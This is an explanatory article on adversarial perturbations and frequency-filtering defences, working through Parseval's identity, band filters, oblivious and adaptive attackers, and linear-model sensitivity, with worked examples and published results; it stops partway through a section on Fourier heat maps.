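# Does Parseval's identity explain why frequency filtering defends against adversarial perturbations?

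## Perturbations, frequency bands and Parseval's identity

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In a photograph, it may change every pixel too slightly for a person to notice and still turn a correct label into a wrong one. The phenomenon predates modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it through work on spam filters in 2004 and credits two separate groups with discovering in 2013 that following gradients is an effective way to find such changes. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that even systems with state-of-the-art accuracy can still lose substantial accuracy under attack.

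One family of defences puts a frequency filter in front of the model. The filter splits an image or a sound into slow and fast variations, removes some of them (usually the fast ones) and passes on the rest. The usual explanation for why this should help is that the filter removes most of the perturbation's energy but little of the signal's. Both amounts can be calculated exactly using Parseval's identity, which states that the total energy of an image or a sound is the sum of the energies of its frequency components.

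### Budgets and attackers

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines an adversarial example as a point x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y, where x is the input, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the perturbation. The number ε is the attacker's budget, and its meaning depends on the norm ‖·‖. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, so under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can change each pixel of an image by at most ε.

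The four-sample perturbation δ = (3, 1, 1, −1) has an ℓ∞ norm of 3. The squares of its entries sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so its ℓ2 norm is √12, about 3.46. In signal processing, this sum of squares is called the energy of δ.

The two budgets can differ greatly in practice, because a tiny change at each pixel adds up over many pixels. For N entries, the ℓ2 norm can be as large as √N times the ℓ∞ norm. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) uses images 299 pixels square, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. With three colour channels, such an image has 268,203 entries, and a perturbation that uses the whole budget at every entry has an ℓ2 norm of about 32.

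Neither norm captures what people notice or what a real attacker could do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such threat models highly limited but defend them, arguing that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. A stated budget also gives researchers something definite to measure. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unperturbed inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on inputs attacked within the budget. An attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the model, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

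Most attacks find δ by gradient ascent. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise L. The gradient of L with respect to the input gives the direction to move each pixel and how strongly the loss responds. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇L), which changes each pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget ε wherever the gradient is not zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps in the direction of steepest ascent, starting from a random point within the budget. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD returns to the nearest point inside, by clipping each entry to ±ε for ℓ∞ or shrinking the whole vector for ℓ2. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from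 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, and PGD remains the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ budgets. The projection in PGD is onto the set of permitted perturbations and does not involve frequencies.

Once a defence is placed in front of the model, it matters what the attacker knows about it. An oblivious attacker chooses δ to raise the loss of the unfiltered model, then submits x + δ to the filtered one. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) uses "oblivious" in this sense, for adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker knows the filter and chooses δ to raise the loss of the filter and model together. The definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give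 a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the adaptive attack comes after the defender has fully specified the defence, and that only the threat model restricts it.

Researchers in the field give far more weight to an adaptive attacker than to one unaware of the defence. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the method, and they call success against an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum". Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) support this view with evidence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They took thirteen defences published at leading conferences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested against some adaptive attack, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one by fitting the attack more carefully to the defence. The distinction matters especially for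 a band filter, because the amount of the perturbation's energy that the filter removes depends on which frequencies the attacker chose.

### The Fourier transform and Parseval's identity

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of N numbers as a combination of N fixed waves. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₀, …, δ_(N−1), the coefficient at frequency k is

D_k = (1/√N) Σₙ δₙ e^(−2πikn/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

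The wave at frequency 0 is constant. For even N, the fastest wave is at k = N/2 and alternates +1, −1, +1, −1. Frequencies k and N − k describe the same rate of variation, and for real data their coefficients are complex conjugates, so a filter that should return real numbers must keep both or remove both. In an image, each wave has two frequencies, one for each axis, but the argument is the same.

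In matrix form D = Fδ. The columns of F are orthogonal to one another, which Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, shows in a line: the inner product of two different waves is a geometric series whose sum has the factor wᴺ − 1, where w = e^(2πi/N), and wᴺ = 1. The factor 1/√N gives each column length 1. A matrix with orthogonal columns of length 1 is unitary, meaning that F†F = I, where F† is the conjugate transpose of F and I the identity matrix. Parseval's identity follows at once:

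‖Fδ‖² = (Fδ)†(Fδ) = δ†F†Fδ

= δ†δ = ‖δ‖².

A signal's energy equals the sum of the energies of its Fourier coefficients. Geometrically, the transform is a change of axes that preserves lengths, so this identity is Pythagoras' theorem in N dimensions.

For δ = (3, 1, 1, −1) the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

| Frequency k | Wave | Coefficient D_k | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 2 | 4 |
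| 1 | (1, i, −1, −i)/2 | 1 − i | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | (1, −i, −1, i)/2 | 1 + i | 2 |

The energies add to 12, as they must.

The form of Parseval's identity depends on how the transform is scaled. Most software leaves out the 1/√N, which changes the example's coefficients to 4, 2 − 2i, 4 and 2 + 2i. Their energies add to 48, four times the correct total. Smith (2007), in *Normalized DFT*, points out that only the scaled version is a pure rotation, though programmers rarely use it because it requires slightly more computation. For the unscaled transform, the identity needs a factor of 1/N and becomes ‖δ‖² = (1/N)‖D‖², as Smith shows in *Rayleigh Energy Theorem (Parseval's Theorem)*, another page of the same textbook. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (Zhang, Jung and Liang, 2019) uses the identity to support a filter, but defines an unscaled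 transform and omits the factor. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between shares of energy, because the same constant multiplies every band.

The proof used only F†F = I, so any other transform with that property also obeys the identity. The important one for images is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which uses real cosine waves and underlies JPEG compression. Strang gives its most popular form, in which the waves are orthogonal and have equal length once the flat one is divided by √2. Scaled to length 1, they form an orthonormal set, and the proof above still holds. On the four-sample perturbation, the orthonormal DCT gives energies of 4, 6.83, 0 and 1.17, which again add to 12. The energy is distributed differently, however, with a third of it in the highest Fourier frequency but only about a tenth in the highest cosine frequency. The percentage of a perturbation's energy that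 lies in the high frequencies therefore depends on the transform and on where "high" is chosen to begin.

### Band filters and the energy split

A band filter keeps some frequencies (the retained band) unchanged and sets the rest (the removed band) to zero. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, define low-pass filtering of an image as taking its Fourier transform, setting to zero everything outside a square centred on the lowest frequency, and transforming back. Zhang and colleagues do the same with a square window of adjustable radius.

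The filter's matrix is P = F†MF, where M is diagonal with a 1 for each retained frequency and a 0 for each removed one. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, M² = M. It follows that P² = P, so filtering a second time changes nothing. P also equals its own conjugate transpose. These two properties make P an orthogonal projection, which drops a perpendicular from a point to a subspace, here the set of all signals made only of retained frequencies.

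Now split the perturbation into what the filter keeps and what it removes, δ = Pδ + (I − P)δ, and expand the energy:

‖δ‖² = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖(I − P)δ‖² + 2 Re⟨Pδ, (I − P)δ⟩.

The last term, the cross term, is zero, because ⟨Pδ, (I − P)δ⟩ = δ†P(I − P)δ = δ†(P − P²)δ and P² = P. There is a more concrete way to see it. The unitary transform preserves inner products as well as lengths, a fact that goes by the name of the *Power Theorem*, so one can compute the cross term frequency by frequency. At each frequency either the kept part or the removed part is zero, and so is their product. What remains is the energy split:

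energy of δ = energy of Pδ + energy of (I − P)δ.

Suppose the filter in the example removes the highest frequency, k = 2. The component at that frequency is (1, −1, 1, −1), with energy 4. Subtracting it from (3, 1, 1, −1) leaves (2, 2, 0, 0), with energy 8. The two energies add up to 12, the energy of (3, 1, 1, −1), because the two pieces are perpendicular: their dot product is 2 − 2 + 0 + 0 = 0.

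The filter is linear, so P(x + δ) = Px + Pδ, and its effect on the perturbation does not depend on the image. It also cannot increase the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. In the worst case, δ lies wholly in the retained band and the filter leaves it unchanged.

This split holds only for a mask of zeros and ones, and only in the ℓ2 norm. If a gentler filter halves a coefficient, the part kept and the part removed each have a quarter of its energy, and the other half is in a cross term that no longer vanishes. The ℓ∞ norm can even grow when energy falls. For example, the fast gradient sign method with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 can produce the perturbation (1, 1, 1, −1). Removing its highest frequency gives (0.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5), which lowers the energy from 4 to 3 but raises the largest single change from 1 to 1.5. The filtered perturbation is then outside the training budget of a model trained to withstand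 changes of up to 1 at each sample. Papers often state the attacker's limit in ℓ∞ and the filter's effect in energy, but a reduction in energy does not translate directly into a reduction in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Where natural images keep their energy

Parseval's identity, applied to the image x instead of the perturbation δ, also gives the energy that a filter removes from the image itself. For natural images, a low-pass filter removes very little, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Strang recalls that the inventors of the DCT derived it from a model of this kind, in which the correlation between nearest neighbours is close to 1. A run of similar values has a large flat component and almost no alternating component. For example, four neighbouring pixels with brightness 10, 12, 13 and 12 have a total energy of 557, of which frequency 0 holds 552.25 and the highest frequency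 only 0.25. Deleting the highest frequency would change each pixel's brightness by 0.25.

Measurements on real photographs agree. Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of the validation images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found them concentrated in the low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies. They therefore use "high frequency" as a relative term that includes noise with a flat spectrum, since a larger share of that noise is at high frequencies than in natural images.

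Flat noise is a useful baseline because a filter that removes a given share of the frequencies removes, on average, the same share of the noise's energy. Sharma and colleagues built several masks to shape attacks, one of which keeps the lowest 128 × 128 cosine frequencies out of 299 × 299, or 18.3 per cent. Used as a filter, this mask would remove about 82 per cent of the energy of flat noise and a far smaller share of a typical photograph's. Whether adversarial perturbations resemble flat noise in this respect has to be measured, and the answer depends on the model and the attack.

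This algebra doesn't involve the model f, so the split holds for every perturbation δ, harmful or harmless. With the filter in place, the model receives Px + Pδ, and Parseval's identity gives the energy of Pδ exactly. This leaves open what, if anything, the identity implies about the model's answer.

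## The view that the filter works because it removes most of the perturbation's energy

In the simplest explanation, the energy account, the perturbation causes the error, so a smaller perturbation should cause fewer errors. A filter that removes most of the perturbation's energy and little of the signal's should therefore restore most of the correct answers. This account appeals to people designing defences because they can check the energies with a Fourier transform before training a model.

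An early example is *Automated Detection System for Adversarial Examples with High-Frequency Noises Sieve* (2019), which makes a "high-frequency noise assumption" and uses a low-pass filter to remove that noise. The system detected adversarial images with accuracies of up to 99.9 per cent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 100 per cent on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. It also recovered the correct class of adversarial images that the model had misclassified.

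*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) surveys defences of this kind, all of which assume a norm-bounded attacker. They do not cover adversarial patches and textures, because these consist of larger blocks of colour that filtering out high frequencies is unlikely to remove.

### The box filter in the Alibaba contest

Zhang and colleagues give the energy account its most explicit form, with a direct appeal to Parseval's identity. They begin from evidence that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, which leaves them open to small high-frequency perturbations. Their remedy is a box mask. With frequency (0, 0) at the centre of the spectrum, and u and v as the vertical and horizontal frequencies, the mask is

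M(u, v) = 1 if |u| ≤ r and |v| ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

The filter keeps a square of (2r + 1)² coefficients. It is differentiable, so gradients can flow through it and the classifier behind it can learn from filtered images.

To see how much each radius keeps, they compute the cumulative spectrum energy, which is the energy of all the coefficients within radius r. As a share of the total, it is

C(r) = Σ |X(u, v)|² over |u|, |v| ≤ r, divided by Σ |X(u, v)|² over all u and v,

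where X is the Fourier transform of the image or the perturbation. By Parseval's identity, C(r) is also the energy of the filtered pixels divided by the energy of the original ones. A curve read off the spectrum therefore gives the exact share of energy that reaches the model.

Their version of the identity omits a scaling factor, 1/50,176 for an image 224 pixels square, but this factor cancels in C(r). *FMVP* (2026), a video defence that also appeals to Parseval's identity, includes the correct scaling in its transform.

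Most of a clean image's energy is in the low frequencies, so C(r) is already close to 1 at a small radius. Zhang and colleagues describe the energy of perturbations as nearly uniform across the spectrum, so C(r) rises slowly for them. A well-chosen radius can then keep most of the image's energy and discard most of the perturbation's.

They tested the filter in a contest hosted by IJCAI 2019, an artificial-intelligence conference. The contest had three tasks, two for different kinds of attack and one for defence, and used product photographs in 110 categories, taken from online shops. For each attacked image, a defence scored the ℓ2 size of the perturbation if it still gave the correct label, and zero if it did not. The final score was the average of these values rather than an accuracy, so a defence did best by withstanding large perturbations.

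Zhang and colleagues, whose entry finished fifth, report that an undefended classifier scored 2.04. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, raised the score to 9.99. The filter alone scored 14.97, and the two together scored 19.05.

These are good results for such a simple method. The filter alone scored about 1.5 times as high as adversarial training, without the computation needed to generate attacks during training. The gains overlapped only partly, since adversarial training added 7.95 points to the undefended score, the filter added 12.93, and the two together added 17.01. But we can't tell from the scores how many images each defence protected, because a few large perturbations can contribute as much to a score as many small ones. We also can't tell how much of the filter's gain came from removing energy and how much from training the classifier on smooth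 images.

The contest's attacks were black-box, so the attackers could not see inside the defended model. They had no gradients from the filter and the classifier behind it, which made them much like an oblivious attacker, who ignores the filter.

### How much a radius of 28 removes

Take an image 224 pixels square and a mask of radius 28. The mask keeps a square of 57 by 57 coefficients out of 224 by 224, which is 3,249 out of 50,176, or about 6.5 per cent. If the perturbation's spectrum is flat, 6.5 per cent of its energy also survives. Suppose that the same mask keeps 99 per cent of the image's energy. The ratio of signal energy to perturbation energy then rises by a factor of

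0.99 / 0.065 ≈ 15.

A fifteenfold reduction in energy is a large improvement for a step that requires two Fourier transforms. The improvement is somewhat less impressive in terms of the attacker's budget, which limits the perturbation's norm, the square root of its energy. A perturbation with 6.5 per cent of its energy left has about 25 per cent of its norm left, so an attacker who keeps using flat perturbations would need an ℓ2 budget about four times larger to deliver the same energy to the model.

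The result also depends on what "nearly uniform" means, which Zhang and colleagues do not define. The calculation above assumes equal energy in every coefficient, but the phrase could instead describe a cumulative curve that rises in a straight line with r. Since the largest possible radius is 112, such a curve would leave 28/112, or 25 per cent, of the energy inside the mask, and the filter would raise the ratio only about fourfold, far less than in the calculation above. A straight line implies more energy per coefficient at low frequencies, because a large square ring contains many more coefficients than a small one but would hold the same energy.

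### Radio signals in a known band

The reasoning is most natural for radio. A transmitter sends data by modulating a wave, varying its phase, amplitude or frequency according to a fixed scheme, and the resulting signal occupies a limited band. Energy outside that band is mostly noise or interference, so a receiver can discard it and lose little of the signal. Receivers did this long before adversarial perturbations were a concern, and *Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) lists narrowband filters among the most widely used components in signal preprocessing. A photograph has no such boundary, because sharp edges and fine texture extend into the highest frequencies.

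*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to modulation classifiers, networks that identify a signal's modulation scheme from a short stretch of it. The dataset, RML2016.10a, has 11 schemes in windows of 128 samples. The samples are complex numbers, so the frequency index k runs from 0 to 127, with the fastest variation at 64. Most of the clean signals' energy was below k = 15, while perturbations made by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD extended over a much wider range.

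They used a second-order Butterworth low-pass filter, a standard design whose gain falls gradually as frequency rises. With a cut-off at index c, it passes a share 1/(1 + (k/c)⁴) of the energy at frequency k, which is half at the cut-off and one seventeenth at twice the cut-off. The energy split does not hold for such a gradual filter, but Parseval's identity still gives the passed energy as a sum over frequencies.

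Researchers tracked two energy ratios as they raised the cut-off towards 64, where the filter passes everything. The first, η, is the energy after filtering divided by the energy before, computed separately for signals and perturbations. The second is the signal-to-perturbation ratio. With cut-offs below 15, the filter kept a larger share of the signal's energy than of the perturbation's. Above 15, the two shares were similar.

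Their detailed results by modulation scheme are for a cut-off of 5. Converted from decibels, some of them are as follows.

| Modulation | Signal energy kept | Perturbation energy kept | Signal-to-perturbation ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK (two phases) | 67% | 41% | 1.6 |
| WBFM (wideband FM) | 95% | 74% | 1.3 |
| PAM4 (four amplitudes) | 68% | 67% | 1.03 |
| AM-SSB (single-sideband AM) | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
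| Average of all 11, in decibels | 64% | 57% | 1.1 |

For ten of the 11 schemes, the ratio moved in the direction that the energy account predicts, but it improved by far less than fifteenfold. One reason is that the perturbations were not flat. They kept more than half of their energy through this filter, whereas a flat perturbation would keep only about 9 per cent. For the exception, single-sideband AM, the filter made the ratio about five times worse by removing 90 per cent of the signal. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues suggest that their filter, which treats positive and negative frequencies alike, is unsuited to a signal that occupies only one side of the spectrum.

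The effect on accuracy was larger. When they added the filter only at test time, accuracy under attack first rose with the cut-off, because a very low cut-off destroys the signal. It then fell as more of the perturbation got through. When they also trained the classifier on filtered signals, accuracy was higher and levelled off instead of falling. Their defence raised accuracy by an average of 19.37 per cent against FGSM attacks and 18.21 per cent against PGD attacks.

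They chose a cut-off of 20, which gave the highest accuracy under every attack. But at cut-offs above 15 the filter removes similar shares of signal and perturbation, so something other than an improved energy ratio, perhaps the retraining, must explain much of the gain.

The full method adds randomized smoothing. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. With 99.9 per cent confidence, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below a computable radius R can change the vote. If the filter comes after the noise, it counts as part of the classifier and the radius is still R. If it comes before the noise, the radius is R/L, where L is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Parseval's identity shows that L is at most 1 for a filter that amplifies no frequency, so filtering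 first does not shrink the radius. This guarantee holds for perturbations with any spectrum and does not depend on the filter removing most of their energy.

Wen and colleagues describe a case where perturbations are close to flat. A transmitter adds a perturbation to its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier will misidentify the modulation, and the eavesdropper filters what it receives. The perturbation has 1 per cent of the signal's energy. The eavesdropper's filter is 135 kHz wide and the sampling rate is 200 kHz, so a flat perturbation would lose 32.5 per cent of its energy. Perturbations from four standard attacks lost between 25 and 31 per cent, if the filter left the signal's own energy almost intact.

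Filtering cut the rate at which these attacks fooled the classifier from 92–98 per cent to 41–45 per cent. That is a fall of more than half, although the perturbations' energy fell by less than a third. An attack that the same team confined to the signal's own band lost very little when filtered.

### The four premises

The argument can be written out with two numbers. Let a be the share of the perturbation's energy that the filter keeps, and b the share of the signal's. Filtering multiplies the signal-to-perturbation ratio by b/a, and Parseval's identity gives both shares exactly. To conclude that the filter will protect the model, the energy account needs four premises:

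1. The perturbation's energy spreads widely over the frequencies, so a is close to the share of frequencies that the filter keeps.
2. The signal's energy concentrates in the retained band, so b is close to 1.
3. The harm that a perturbation does is proportional to the energy that remains after filtering.
4. The attacker is fixed, so δ is the same with the filter as without it.

If all four claims hold, the filter with radius 28 reduces the harm about fifteenfold. Parseval's identity does not imply any of these claims, which concern perturbations, signals, models and attackers.

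The claim that the signal's energy is concentrated at low frequencies has the broadest support. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) finds that the energy of clean images falls off as a power law, with most of it at low frequencies. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses the same property in a defence that keeps the low-frequency amplitudes of the attacked image, because natural images have large components there and the perturbations hardly change them.

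Evidence for a wide spread is less direct. *DefenseSplat* (2026), a filtering defence for software that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, measures how well the software matches images after an attack. On the Tanks-and-Temples scenes, the matching rate fell by 3.45 per cent in the low frequencies and 15.25 per cent in the high ones. These figures measure damage, not energy, but they show why a designer would filter the high band. In the same experiments, the damage shifted towards low frequencies as the attacks grew stronger, so a cut-off chosen for weak attacks may not work against strong ones.

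The premise about harm often goes unstated, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to stating it in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*. They argue that any denoising that brings a radio signal closer to its clean version provides some defence. Instead of a filter, they use a neural network that learns to predict clean signals from noisy ones, and they report robust accuracy under PGD at least 20.58 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with adversarial training.

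In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed 1,000 images through low-pass filters of shrinking radius and compared how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, represented them internally before and after. The representations of clean images changed gradually, while those of adversarial images changed abruptly, even when the perturbation budget was only 1/255. This is what one would expect if the filter were removing the perturbation. The difficulty for this view is that Gaussian noise with a larger budget, 4/255, barely altered the representation. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's sensitivity in the middle and high frequencies.

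The assumption of a fixed attacker comes partly from how researchers run their tests. It is a fair approximation for a black-box contest, where attackers can't access the defended model, but it is much harder to justify once the attacker knows the filter. Zhang and colleagues could train a classifier behind their box mask because gradients pass through it, and this also lets an adaptive attacker compute a perturbation for the filter and classifier together.

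## The view that the model's sensitivity in each band decides the outcome

The energy account does not depend on the model. Two classifiers behind the same filter receive the same reduced perturbation, so the account predicts the same benefit for both. According to the main rival explanation, the benefit depends on how strongly each model responds in each frequency band. A filter helps if the model is sensitive to the frequencies it removes, and does nothing if the model did not respond to them anyway. For a linear model, this can be proved in a few lines, and the proof also shows what an attacker gains by knowing about the filter.

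### A linear model behind a filter

Let g(x) = w·x, where w holds one weight for each entry of the input and the sign of g(x) gives the class. A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ. With a band filter P in front, the change is

w·(Pδ) = (Pw)·δ,

because P equals its own conjugate transpose and can move across the product. Filtering the input of a linear model therefore has the same effect as filtering its weights. Let ρ be the share of the weights' energy that lies in the retained band:

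ρ = ‖Pw‖² / ‖w‖².

Parseval's identity is useful in this explanation too, because applying it to the model instead of the perturbation gives ρ as a sum over the Fourier coefficients of w.

Suppose the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε and wants to lower the output as far as possible. An oblivious attacker sets δ = −εw/‖w‖, which would lower the unfiltered output by ε‖w‖. Behind the filter, the output falls by

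ε (Pw)·w / ‖w‖ = ε ‖Pw‖² / ‖w‖ = ρ · ε‖w‖,

so a fraction ρ of the effect survives. An adaptive attacker sets δ = −εPw/‖Pw‖ and lowers the output by ε‖Pw‖, which is √ρ · ε‖w‖. This perturbation lies wholly in the retained band, and the filter removes none of its energy.

| Share ρ | Effect left to an oblivious attacker | Effect left to an adaptive attacker | Distance to the boundary multiplied by |
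|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1/4 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 1/16 | 6.25% | 25% | 4 |
| 1/100 | 1% | 10% | 10 |

The energy account correctly predicts how much effect the oblivious attacker loses. The perturbation is a multiple of w, so the filter keeps a share ρ of both its energy and its effect. The account fails for the adaptive attacker, who loses three quarters of the effect when ρ = 1/16 even though the filter removes none of the perturbation's energy. This attacker loses effect because the perturbation has to avoid the frequencies where the unfiltered model was most sensitive.

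The last column of the table follows from the distance between an input and the decision boundary, the set of points where w·x = 0. This distance is |w·x|/‖w‖ without the filter and |w·Px|/‖Pw‖ with the filter. If the signal lies entirely in the retained band, then Px = x and the distance grows by a factor of ‖w‖/‖Pw‖ = 1/√ρ. If the filter also removes part of the signal, the numerator changes as well, and the distance may shrink.

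Accuracy need not change in proportion to any of these numbers. A perturbation that pushes an input just over the decision boundary fails once the filter removes a little of its effect, while one that pushes the input far past the boundary can lose most of its effect and still succeed. This may be why the filter in Wen and colleagues' radio experiments reduced the attacks' success rate by a larger percentage than it reduced their energy.

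### Removing 99 per cent of the energy and none of the effect

Take a model that averages four pixels, so that w = (1, 1, 1, 1)/4. It responds only to frequency 0. Now take the perturbation

δ = (10.95, −8.95, 10.95, −8.95),

which is the sum of a flat part (1, 1, 1, 1), with energy 4, and an alternating part 9.95 × (1, −1, 1, −1), with energy 396. A filter that keeps only frequency 0 removes 99 per cent of the energy. The average rises by 1 without the filter and by 1 with it.

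Conversely, if the model responded only to the alternating part, and 99 per cent of the perturbation's energy were in the flat part, the same filter would remove 1 per cent of the energy but all of the perturbation's effect on the model.

A competent attacker who has this model's gradient would not waste 99 per cent of an ℓ2 budget. But perturbations built for another model, or under an ℓ∞ budget, need not align with w, and random noise does not. If the model has ρ = 1, a filter can remove most of the energy of noise with a flat spectrum without changing the output.

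The remaining energy does set a ceiling on the harm. If the filter keeps a share a of the perturbation's energy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|(Pw)·δ| ≤ ‖Pw‖ ‖Pδ‖ = √(ρa) · ‖w‖ ‖δ‖.

The oblivious attacker, with a = ρ, reaches this ceiling at ρ, and the adaptive attacker, with a = 1, reaches it at √ρ. In the four-pixel example, the ceiling is √0.01 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, which equals the actual change. A small a therefore guarantees that the effect is small relative to ‖w‖‖δ‖, but not that the effect was larger before filtering.

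### How training changes ρ

If the signals have no energy in the removed band, a good training method may leave the model with no sensitivity there. The maximum-margin classifier is the linear model whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. When a linear model can separate the data, this classifier also withstands the largest perturbation. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses this known result to connect training methods with robustness. With labels yₙ of +1 or −1, the maximum-margin classifier minimises ‖w‖ subject to yₙ w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every training signal xₙ.

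Suppose every xₙ lies in the retained band. Replacing w with Pw leaves every product w·xₙ unchanged and, by the energy split, reduces ‖w‖ unless w was already in that band. The minimum-norm w therefore satisfies Pw = w, so ρ = 1. Filtering this classifier's input does not make it more robust, even though the filter removes most of the energy of a flat perturbation.

Ordinary training approaches this solution slowly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, but that the error in direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps. Each step adds a combination of training signals to w. If those signals all lie in the retained band, training never changes the weights in the removed band,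 so they keep any random values they started with. Their share of the energy falls only because the other weights grow, whereas a filter would remove this leftover sensitivity at once.

Real signals also contain noise in bands that carry no information about the class, and with few examples a model can fit that noise. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, work out a case with 100 dimensions, of which one carries the label and 99 carry noise. By their formulas, about 99.96 per cent of the weights' energy is in the informative direction after one training step on 10,000 examples. With ten examples, the share would be about 72 per cent, and a filter that kept only that direction would then help by removing the other 99.

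The architecture also matters. Faghri and colleagues draw on a result that gradient descent on linear convolutional networks favours solutions with few non-zero Fourier coefficients. A plain linear model can compute every function these networks can, but training on the same data can give the two models different values of ρ.

Deep networks show a similar dependence on their training signals. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only the lowest 16 × 16 of their 32 × 32 cosine frequencies. They then searched each frequency band for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer. In the high frequencies this perturbation was very large, so the network had become nearly invariant there without any filter in front of it. Another network, first trained on the original images, depended heavily on high frequencies and had an accuracy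 of only 27.45 per cent on filtered images. A few more epochs of training on filtered images made it nearly invariant to high frequencies too.

To test whether the data caused this pattern, they also swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the sensitive and insensitive bands largely changed places. CIFAR-10 was a weaker test because the networks trained on its original images were about equally sensitive across the spectrum.

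### From weights to gradients

A network has no single weight vector w, but near a given input its gradient plays the same part. For small δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

With the filter in front, the chain rule gives the gradient P∇f(Px), and the share ρ varies from one input to the next. The oblivious attacker uses the gradient at x, while the filtered model responds according to the gradient at Px. If these gradients point in different directions, the share ρ no longer holds for the oblivious attacker, even for a tiny perturbation.

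For larger perturbations, the curvature of the boundary also matters. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tested how accurate the linear formula is for image networks. They chose random m-dimensional subspaces of the d-dimensional input space and compared the smallest successful perturbation inside each subspace with the smallest one overall. A random subspace contains about m/d of the gradient's energy, so the linear formula predicts a ratio of √(d/m).

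The test used averages over 1,000 images for each of four networks. With m/d = 1/16, the formula predicts a ratio of 4, and the measured averages were within about 2 per cent of it. With m/d = 1/100, it predicts 10, and the averages were 4 to 10 per cent higher. These results strongly support the factor 1/√ρ in networks of that period. The test doesn't give a value of ρ for a low-pass filter, because a frequency band is not a random subspace and may contain far more or less of the gradient than its size suggests.

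The proof also requires a flatter boundary when the retained band is narrower. The boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 80 times the distance from the input to the boundary for a subspace with 1/16 of the dimensions, and at least about 500 times for one with 1/100 of them. Fawzi and colleagues plotted cross-sections of the boundaries and found them nearly flat except at corners where the boundaries with two different classes meet. The approximation can also fail where the gradient at the input is almost zero but grows quickly a short distance away. An attack that recomputes the gradient over many steps can then do much more damage than the value at x would suggest.

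### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity without gradients, by adding one wave at a time to images and counting errors. For each pair of vertical and horizontal frequencies (i, j), they built a real-valued pattern U of ℓ2 norm 1 whose Fourier transform is zero except at (i, j) and its mirror image. They changed each image x to x + rvU, where v sets the size of the perturbation and r is +1 or −1 at random. A Fourier heat map shows the error rate at every (i, j), with the lowest frequency in the centre. All the perturbations in a map have the same energy, so the map would be a single colour if energy alone determined the harm.

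The CIFAR-10 experiment used noise of norm 4 and 1,000 test images, and compared three kinds of training. The naturally trained model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, both made the model much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. In a separate test with noise of norm 8 confined to a narrow band at the lowest frequencies, the naturally trained model had less than half the error rate of the other two.

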